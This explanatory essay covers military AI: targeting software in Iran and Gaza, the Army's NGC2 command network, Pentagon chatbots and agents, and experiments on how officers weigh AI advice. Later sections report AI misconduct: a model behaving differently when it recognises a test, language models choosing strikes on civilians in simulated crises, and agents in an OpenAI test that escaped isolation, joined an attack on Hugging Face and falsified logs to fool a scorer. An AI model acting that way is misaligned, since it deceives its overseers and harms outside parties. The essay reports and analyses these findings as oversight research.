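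If these accounts are right, the officers relied on a check that Palantir's software was not making, even if the company is correct that the software worked as designed. They had misjudged their own force's equipment, much as Israel had with the Gaza barrier. Better image recognition might have helped, because the playground was visible, but only if someone had set the software to compare the images with the database.

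This explanation is still provisional. Much of the coverage traces back to Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on unnamed officials who had reasons to spread the blame. The Pentagon's report was nearly complete for months, and in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Other strikes also killed civilians, and without the official findings outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes or how often software contributed.

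Maven's speed may also have misled leaders about the war as a whole. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed. But nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The number of targets hit is a poor measure of whether the enemy will stop fighting, and producing targets faster raises that number whether or not the strategy is working.

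Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, is more cautious about what automatic targeting can do. He told Military Times that it finds fewer than half of the targets on his front because the Russians camouflage them. He thinks it suits large offensives against targets in the open. Iran's fixed bases were more like those targets, so Maven's results there may be a poor guide to how it would perform against an army that hides.

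### How long officers checked Lavender's recommendations

Israel has used two machine-learning systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends places, such as tunnels and rocket launchers, partly by finding small changes in satellite pictures. Lavender uses data about people to score how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phone numbers often raises the score.

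The journalist Yuval Abraham published the first detailed accounts of Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point had as many as 37,000 people on its list. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims, summarises them as saying that the army knew Lavender was only 90 percent accurate and that its officers spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that it belonged to a man. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* gives the typical time as 20 seconds and quotes the description of the officers as a "rubber stamp".

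If the 90 percent applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would have removed any women among them but none of the men. Fortune reported that the training data also included some civil defence workers. Their inclusion could have raised the scores of people who merely lived and communicated like them.

The army replied that the software's output was advisory and that people made the decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). A spokesman denied that the army had automatically approved any attack on a Hamas member with 15 to 20 expected civilian deaths (The Washington Times, 2024). His denial addressed the allegation about how many civilian deaths the army would accept, but did not address how long an officer looked at each name.

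*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation published in December 2024, is based on documents and more than a dozen interviews. According to the text in the NZ Herald, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. An Israeli intelligence official said an officer had to sign off on every recommendation.

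Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The newly reported review times contradict the claim that reviews generally lasted seconds, but the range covers both systems, and the five-hour reviews may have been mostly of buildings and tunnels.

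Dwoskin's sources also confirmed part of the first account. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male. Practice therefore seems to have varied by unit and by week. Both sets of sources were anonymous, and neither said what share of strikes followed a hasty review.

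A shortage of time explains only part of this. Half an hour for each of 37,000 names comes to 18,500 hours, or about 62 hours for each of the roughly 300 soldiers working around the clock at the army's target centre, although they also had Gospel's recommendations to review. The army chose how much checking to require, and it wanted many targets quickly. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, boasted that Israeli analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

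The NZ Herald also describes a much simpler calculation, which one unit used to estimate how many civilians were still in a district. The unit divided the number of mobile phones there by the number of residents. A result of 25 percent or less showed as a green light, and a commander could then consider bombing. Suppose all 1,000 residents of a district are still at home, but half are children without phones, and half of the adults' phones have run out of power. The unit would count 250 phones, or 25 percent of the number of residents, and the light would turn green.

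Senior commanders had less chance of noticing such weaknesses than the people who ran the software. An analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but the daily reports for senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew.

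## Networked command software and AI agents

US Army officers have used separate computer systems for artillery, supplies and airspace, each with its own data. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, complained that Army data was "siloed in all these different places", according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to combine the data and show every headquarters the same picture.

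GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as four layers. Radios and satellite links move the data, and computers store it. The data layer gives every program a common source, and the top layer is the applications that soldiers use. One of the main features, a shared map of the battlefield, was still in development in August 2026. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025), Colonel Michael Kaloostian, who led the Army's work on command networks, promised "complete situational awareness through a wireless tablet".

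If every headquarters reads from a common source, a minister's staff can open the battalion's own entry. This could remove one old cause of error, the small exaggerations that add up as a report passes up the chain of command. But a battalion commander who inflates the original entry will mislead every headquarters at once.

A shared map can also mislead when units stop reporting. If enemy fire destroys 20 of a brigade's 100 vehicles, along with their radios, a program that counts only the vehicles still reporting will show 80 out of 80 in good order. A better program will mark the other 20 as silent, but it cannot determine whether they are wrecked, jammed or parked in a valley with no signal.

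### What the exercises measured

To measure whether NGC2 gives commanders a truer picture, the Army could stop an exercise at random moments, ask each commander where his units are and how many of their vehicles can move, and compare the answers with the umpires' records. Accounts of the 2025 and 2026 exercises by the Army, GAO and the reporters who attended give no such figures.

Accounts of the software mostly cover users' opinions and speed. After a battalion tried an early version in March 2025, soldiers said that it gave them faster communications and more complete data. That September, Anduril, the company leading the work, said that howitzer crews at Fort Carson in Colorado had fired 26 live missions with its software "in seconds", while crews using the old system struggled with delays. Anduril was describing its own product, and its account covers how quickly the guns fired but not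 whether headquarters knew the state of its guns.

According to GAO, the Army's test command concluded in a detailed report that an exercise in January and February 2026 had validated key capabilities and that the communication links were resilient, though the exercise had not fully stressed them. Tests of how the data layer works when links are jammed or broken were still to come. In May a whole division fought through simulated cyber and electronic attacks, but the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) gives no numerical results.

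The most informative accounts come from reporters who watched about 10,000 soldiers use NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) found that soldiers generally valued the live tracking of friendly units. This is modest evidence that they had a better picture of their own forces, since they would probably notice if the map often misplaced nearby units, though they would be less likely to notice errors about units they could not see. Some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed, connections failed fairly often, and equipment overheated until soldiers covered the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* adds that some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets.

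### The memo of September 2025

On 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the Army announced the prototype contract, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, signed an internal memo on the platform's security. He wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, could not see what users were doing, and "cannot verify that the software itself is secure". He judged that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access.

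*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, says that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The platform also hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 possible flaws that still needed review. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes Chiulli's complaint of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

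Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, its partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the weaknesses. In a Reuters report carried by The Sunday Guardian, he said he thought only one application still had weaknesses and that many fixes had taken days or weeks.

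None of these replies shows that Chiulli was wrong in September. Palantir's reply covered its own software, while much of the memo concerned access rules, missing logs and other companies' applications. The claim that the faults were soon resolved is plausible, but the Army published no second assessment to support it. Better evidence came in July 2026, when officials told Axios that they scanned each application's code before admitting it. Monitoring tools had also detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically, so the Army could by then see at least some of what its software did.

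The Army also compares well with the programme offices that GAO described in 2018, which trusted their lists of security controls, because an official looked early and reported bluntly. But a minister who read only Anduril's 30 September article about the howitzers would not have known that the memo existed.

NGC2 is also a test of Jeffrey Ding's argument that military software should be developed in short cycles with its users. An early version made soldiers type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and commanders got the companies to change it. Under the older method, they might not have found this problem until the final tests. But the memo shows that working quickly also meant new applications arrived before anyone had checked them.

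### The programme in 2026

Until June 2026 the Army tried two versions of NGC2, one led by Anduril in the 4th Infantry Division and one led by Lockheed Martin in the 25th. It then put Anduril in charge of a single data layer for both divisions. A single layer is simpler to maintain and lets the divisions share data more easily, but a fault in it can now affect both.

After the July exercise the Army declared NGC2 ready to expand. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, called it "functional but not optimized" in *Army leaders*, a release on DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. In late September Anduril received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion. Nine other companies will share $93.6 million to write more applications (Ceder 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

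I Corps, which commands Army forces in the Pacific, has begun receiving NGC2. Its commander said in October that the pace of delivery depended on resources he did not control, according to Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*. The Army hopes to equip eleven divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had neither a schedule of which units would receive the system after 2027 nor an estimate of the total cost. A draft of the 2026 defence bill in Congress would have withheld half the development money until the Army submitted a report, according to The Washington Times (2025).

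### Forty applications

NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Forty applications form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). If each application works 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all forty work at once only about 67 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁰). For all forty to work at once 99 percent of the time, each would have to work about 99.975 percent of the time.

A shared data layer reduces the number of links among 40 applications from 780 to 40, because each application connects only to the layer. But the applications can still affect one another through the data. Suppose a tank company's position stops updating, and the map shows it where it was an hour ago. A planning application uses the old position to choose a route, a supply application sends fuel along that route, and an artillery application treats the company's real location as empty. Every program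 has worked as designed, and an officer who wants to know why the fuel went to the wrong place must trace the error through several vendors' software, some of which may have changed since last week.

In this way, ordinary programs can become opaque when joined, even if an engineer could read every line of each one. Testing the pairs is only a partial remedy, because at one pair a day, 780 pairs take more than two years, and each new version of an application means retesting 39 of them. If each of the nine new companies adds one application, the total rises from 40 to 49 and the number of pairs from 780 to 1,176.

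The 67 percent figure also depends on applications failing independently, which they do not. They share the data layer, the radios and often a generator. They run in the same heat, and an attacker who gets into one may reach the rest. The effect can be seen by comparing forty applications that fail separately with forty that stop only when the data layer does, all at once, 1 percent of the time.

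| | Separate failures | Failure of the data layer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given application is working | 99% | 99% |
| Average number out of action | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that all 40 are working | 67% | 99% |
| Chance that all 40 are out of action | practically zero | 1% |

A report on individual applications would look the same whether they fail separately or through a shared layer. Soldiers whose applications fail separately are often without one and learn to manage. With a shared layer, they have the complete system nearly all the time and may be unpractised at working without it when it fails. So 67 percent is probably too high an estimate of how often something will be wrong, and the same calculation badly understates the risk of losing every application at once.

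Shared data also weakens a check officers have long used. If the supply staff and the operations staff keep separate records and disagree about where a battalion is, someone will call the battalion. If both read the same entry, they will agree even when it is wrong, and their agreement may look like confirmation. The soldiers who kept whiteboard maps in July had a second record that did not depend on the network.

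### From the flash crash to a flash war

Programs that work as designed can do harm together, as happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Share indexes, already down about 4 percent that day, fell another 5 or 6 percent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The two federal agencies that regulate the markets traced the fall largely to one order, in which a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target each minute was to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

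High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If other programs pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have arrived. Prices steadied after the Chicago exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds.

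Even with detailed trading records, people kept arguing about the cause. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the fall.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, used the 2010 stock market flash crash in his book *Army of None* (2018) to warn of a "flash war". Suppose two rivals each send armed drone boats into a disputed strait. A boat from one side swerves to avoid a collision, the other side's software classifies the turn as an attack and fires, and the first side's boats fire back. Each government may have tested its own boats thoroughly, but neither could test them against the other's because both keep their software secret. An exchange can halt trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no one has the authority to make two hostile navies stop firing, and their losses can't be reversed.

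The comparison has limits. The trading programs all reacted to the same prices in linked markets, while opposing forces can react only to what their sensors detect of each other. Missiles take minutes to arrive and fleets take days, which leaves time for the two sides to telephone each other. A flash war would also require governments to let weapons fire without a person's approval, and Horowitz argues that armed forces are reluctant to give up that control. No war has begun in this way, so the argument that one could happen rests mainly on analogy. It is most persuasive for weapons that already have to react in seconds, such as missile defences and cyber tools.

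A slower version seems more likely. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said at the end of the July exercise that whichever side can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest wins. If both sides in a crisis believe this, each has a reason to shorten its checks, and officers who approve a recommendation in a few seconds will not slow events much.

### Chatbots and agents at the Pentagon

NGC2 includes some AI, but most Pentagon staff use AI through GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, more than two million people were using the site in a single week (Graham, 2026). The site added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August. All three are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use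 such tools for planning, logistics and administration, and to draft reports to Congress.

Since March 2026, staff have also been able to build their own AI agents for unclassified work, as Google announced in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). It is unclear how many exist. In June the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, put the number at "hundreds of thousands". Days later its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of more than 100,000, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). He may have counted only custom agents or only those still in use. Most of the agents probably do dull and harmless work.

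A general staff also learns about its own forces through paperwork. Suppose a unit reports that its vehicles run but lack spare tracks, and a language model summarises the reports at each of four levels of command. If each summary has an 80 percent chance of keeping the warning, it reaches the top about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The warning can be lost without anyone lying, and the summaries that omit it may still read well. Human staff officers leave things out too, so measurements are needed to show whether the software makes this worse, but a busy officer may read fewer of the original reports once he has a fluent summary.

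The Pentagon is also trying out AI agents in its process for approving new software for its networks. Stanley said generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that people now do by typing long documents. This could give officials more time to examine the software itself. If they instead use that time to approve more programs, they will know those programs mainly through AI-generated documents.

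### Models in simulated command

The American armed forces have also begun to try language models in operational planning. Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building agents for the American commands in Europe and the Pacific under Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon awarded in March 2025. The agents draft plans and test them in simulated wars.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how such models choose targets. Three ordinary commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, played state leaders in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models chose actions each turn, and Drinkall counted their strikes on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. All three models broke this rule, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as the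 crises went on, with the average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. He compares the models with one another, so his results cannot be used to judge whether officers would have chosen better. The more important result is that LLaMA chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini in the same kind of crisis. A headquarters that replaces one model with another may therefore get different advice without changing its instructions. The rise over time also matters, because a test with one question and one answer would miss it.

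A further weakness of testing language models is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and follows its instructions in all of those. In 1,000 test tasks it will break its instructions about five times, so testers will put the rate at 0.5 percent. Running 10,000 tests will only make the same wrong estimate look more precise. Testers have to make the tests harder to tell from real work, or watch the model while it does real work.

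### Depending on the supplier

The Pentagon needs the companies' help to do either of these well. A customer who uses a model through a supplier's service sees his own questions and the model's answers. The company usually keeps the weights, the training data and the records of its own tests, and any further access depends on the contract. The security clearance for the three models on GenAI.mil covers how safely the service stores and processes data, not how the models behave.

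Early in 2026 a contract dispute led the Pentagon to declare Anthropic, the maker of the model Claude, a "supply-chain risk" and order staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic had wanted terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. In August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. An official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid relying on any single AI supplier. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one, but the Pentagon must learn to judge each supplier's model.

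Even the supplier may not know what its models are doing, as OpenAI did not in July 2026. It had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI was still working out what had happened during the investigation. According to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, OpenAI has since said that agents had been using similar message boards in training since May.

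Many of the agents knew they were in a test and tried to work out how it would be scored. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. Chiulli had criticised NGC2 for keeping no logs of its users' actions, but a log of an agent's actions is reliable only if the agent cannot alter it.

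The incident is a poor guide to how often a military agent would misbehave. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and much of the activity came from an unusually persistent, unreleased model. An agent that fills in travel forms has less reason to break out and fewer tools for doing so. But the difficulty of supervising agents extends beyond this incident. OpenAI had built the models and ran the computers they worked on, yet it still lost track of the agents. The Pentagon would normally know less about a supplier's model, although it can restrict what an agent may reach on Pentagon networks.

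The investigators depended on OpenAI too. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had disclosed any important cuts. They spent six days on its premises and received more than a thousand long records. These were far too many to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also admitted considering that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stood by their conclusions.

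## Experiments on how officers judge AI advice

American policy requires people to exercise judgment over the use of force, so the safety of software such as Maven depends partly on how officers treat its recommendations. Patriot crews showed automation bias in 2003 when they relied on a machine that was wrong. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A commander who tries to correct one mistake by telling officers to raise or lower their trust in the software is likely to make the other worse.

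Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experimental test of automation bias in a military group. Their subjects were cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers.

### The aircraft task

In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus on their course marks. Each cadet classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. The cadets practised on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback, then classified ten more. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of these, and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

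After a cadet answered a question, a supposed team member usually recommended an answer, and the cadet could keep his own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used an earlier survey in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had done the same task. They selected the 702 respondents who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted mistakes only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

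| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their own answer after right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The table has two rates for following wrong advice because they are shares of different totals. The officers followed wrong advice in 20 of all 516 rounds, or 3.9 percent, but that total includes rounds in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, or roughly 258, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8 percent. The same calculation gives 18 percent for the civilians. The adjusted figures come from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and allows for differences in age,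 sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. These adjustments barely changed the result. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a general who wants to know how often his officers would follow an AI's wrong advice.

The 45 percent rate of algorithm aversion is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted every round in which a participant kept their first answer after correct advice, which was about nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. The count seems to include people whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to switch. If cadets' first answers were correct in 77 percent of rounds, as in practice, even perfect use of the advice would have produced "aversion" in about 38 percent of all rounds, compared with 26 percent for the civilians. The cadets' measured rate was 6 points above their minimum and the civilians' was 19 points above theirs,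 so the cadets may have made better use of correct advice too. This is a rough estimate, since people may do worse under time pressure than in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. They did not vary the cadets' training, so they could not measure its effect. The two groups also differed in several other ways.

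One difference between the cadets and the civilians was skill. The civilians' score of 52 percent is close to chance when there are only two possible answers, so many of them may have been guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system they have been told is well tested, and it is odd to call this a bias. The cadets had better reason to stick to their answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice pictures are too few to measure skill well. Someone who is right 77 percent of the time in the long run will still get two or more of the five wrong about a third of the time.

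The two groups also answered at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair, but people who have seen chatbots make confident mistakes may check any machine's advice more carefully, so civilians tested in 2025 might have done better than those tested in 2022. The cadets were also all American and mostly men, while the civilians came from nine countries and were mostly women.

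The cadets knew more about AI, with about 14 percent answering both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3 percent of the original 9,000 adults. Yet in the statistical model, knowledge and experience of AI made no measurable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets, although a study with so few errors could miss a moderate effect.

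The gap between the groups is unlikely to be chance, because the model's margins of error don't overlap. They run from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians. But the cadets made only twenty errors, too few to show which kinds of cadets made them or what kind of advice misled them.

The cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded a unit in war. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis behind the study was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty advice. A survey that cadets complete in about 12 minutes for a few bonus marks can hardly test this, even with a time limit on each picture. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and officers later in their careers.

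Over all ten rounds, the cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was not (4.6 percent). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it was sensible given what they had been told. But the cadets were trusting a claim they could not check, and the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer is in the same position when headquarters tells him that a system has passed its trials. The Air Force's missile detector had done well in its trials before it failed with a new sensor.

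### The nine-country study

The civilian data came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. They gave each participant a score for knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, then measured how often people switched their answers after AI advice. The estimated switching rate rose from 20 percent at the bottom of the scale to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the top.

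The rise is better supported than the fall because few participants scored near the top of the scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The officers who will run military AI should be in this upper range.

Because the advice was sometimes right, people who switched less often did not necessarily judge it better. Horowitz and Kahn provide some evidence on how well people judged advice, for those who had done badly during practice. Of the switches that changed whether an answer was right, only about half were improvements among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This suggests knowledge of AI can help people choose when to take advice, although the result for the most knowledgeable again depends on a small group.

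### Senior officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's accuracy, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in the technology in each description from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

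| Feature | Version with lower trust | Version with higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared between person and machine: 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission | – | High: 0.67 |
| Regulation | – | International: 0.67; American: 0.66 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest number: 0.47 | – |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no measurable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of falling behind would make officers trust AI more. Lushenko concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines. An earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), described service members as questioning the merits of teaming up with machines. But most average ratings were above the scale's midpoint, so the officers seem to have been mildly trusting.

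The officers rated descriptions of the technology and were not given any advice to accept or reject. People who say they distrust full autonomy may still leave a weapon in automatic mode, as the Army did with the Patriot. The descriptions also told the officers how accurate the technology was and how many people it had killed. In a real war, they would have to estimate its accuracy themselves before seeing the results. Lushenko presents the study as evidence about decisions at the highest level, but the officers were judging technology that the Army was using in the field. He argues that their attitudes would carry over.

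There is little other research on senior people. According to Lushenko, a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues asked senior British officers about their attitudes and found that similar considerations mattered to them. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) mentions a Taiwan crisis simulation that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, ran in 2024. Leaders in the simulation hesitated to act on an AI's recommendations and slowed their decisions by questioning its logic. This is evidence about behaviour rather than attitudes, but the delay was a mistake only if the advice was good.

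### Predicting when a system will fail

None of these experiments measured whether a commander can predict when a system will fail. At West Point the advice was right or wrong at random, so the cadets had no pattern to learn.

How often officers trust a machine is a poor measure of how well they judge its advice. Suppose half of all days are foggy, and a system identifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly in clear weather but only 40 percent in fog. An officer working alone identifies 70 percent correctly in both conditions.

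| When the officer follows the system | Share of cases in which he follows it | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 67.5% |
| Never | 0% | 70% |
| At random | 50% | 68.75% |
| Only in clear weather | 50% | 82.5% |
| Only in fog | 50% | 55% |

Three of these officers trust the system equally often, but their results range from 55 to 82.5 percent. All three could give the same answer to a survey asking how much they trust it. The officer who does best only needs to know that the system is unreliable in fog, not how its software works.

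Researchers could test this skill by letting officers work with a real system for several days and asking them before each case how likely the system was to be right. They could then change the sensor or the terrain without warning and see how quickly the officers' estimates fell. The method would suit target identification, where an officer sees many cases and learns the right answer to each. It would be much harder to use with a general who receives one plan for one campaign.

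The West Point task also could not measure a common kind of automation bias, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. Participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their answers.

### Acting on advice nobody can explain

Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an officer at US Army Cyber Command, expect the best military AI to propose plans that commanders cannot understand. Their example is AlphaGo, a program that beat Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, with the help of a move that experts first took for a mistake. They argue that the more original a machine's advice is, the harder it will be to explain. The machine might give a reassuring explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. A commander who refuses such advice could lose to an enemy who accepts it.

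Hill and Blair propose replacing explanation with cross-checking. Several independently built AIs would work on the same problem, and a commander could trust an answer if the AIs agreed on it. If they disagreed, people would investigate. Artillery units use a similar check, firing only when separate calculations of where to aim agree closely enough.

This procedure would tend to filter out the advice it is supposed to make usable. If one AI finds a brilliant plan that the others miss, the AIs will disagree, and the plan will go to an officer who is assumed to be unable to understand it. When the AIs agree, they may share a mistake, because developers have trained them on the same wargames. The comparison with artillery is also weaker than it seems, because gunners can see where a shell lands and correct their aim, but a general cannot run a trial invasion first. Cross-checking is more useful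 for routine advice, where an unusual answer is more likely to be wrong than brilliant.

### Handlers and subordinates

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers should initially think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, like dog handlers, rather than as users. A dog handler can't explain how the animal recognises a scent, but he trains with it, learns what it does well and answers for what it does. Wood thinks this approach would also make responsibility clearer when a machine causes harm. He separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its conduct, since software that reliably finds enemy vehicles may not factor in the civilians beside them.

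Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways and intends the comparison as a starting point. Its biggest weakness is that a handler's knowledge of his dog lasts, whereas an update can change how software behaves without changing how its screen looks. A handler may also notice when a dog is tired or confused, but the Air Force's missile detector reported just as much confidence when it was failing. The comparison would work better if armed forces retrained crews after each update, but that would slow down the updates.

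In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) compare the machine with a subordinate. Many Western armies teach mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues think that close human control will hold back increasingly capable robots, and that officers should command them in a similar way.

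Mission command depends on subordinates who notice that the situation has changed and still understand what their commander wants. But a machine-learning component is least reliable when the situation changes. A lieutenant can radio back that his orders no longer make sense, while software may give no warning. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

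### Trained judgment

Another proposal is to improve the people who use the system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that soldiers with good character and well-trained judgment can use an opaque system responsibly if they know enough about what it does. They accept that putting a person in charge is not enough by itself, but they think experienced people notice things that no programmer could write as rules, such as a reason to spare an enemy they could legally attack.

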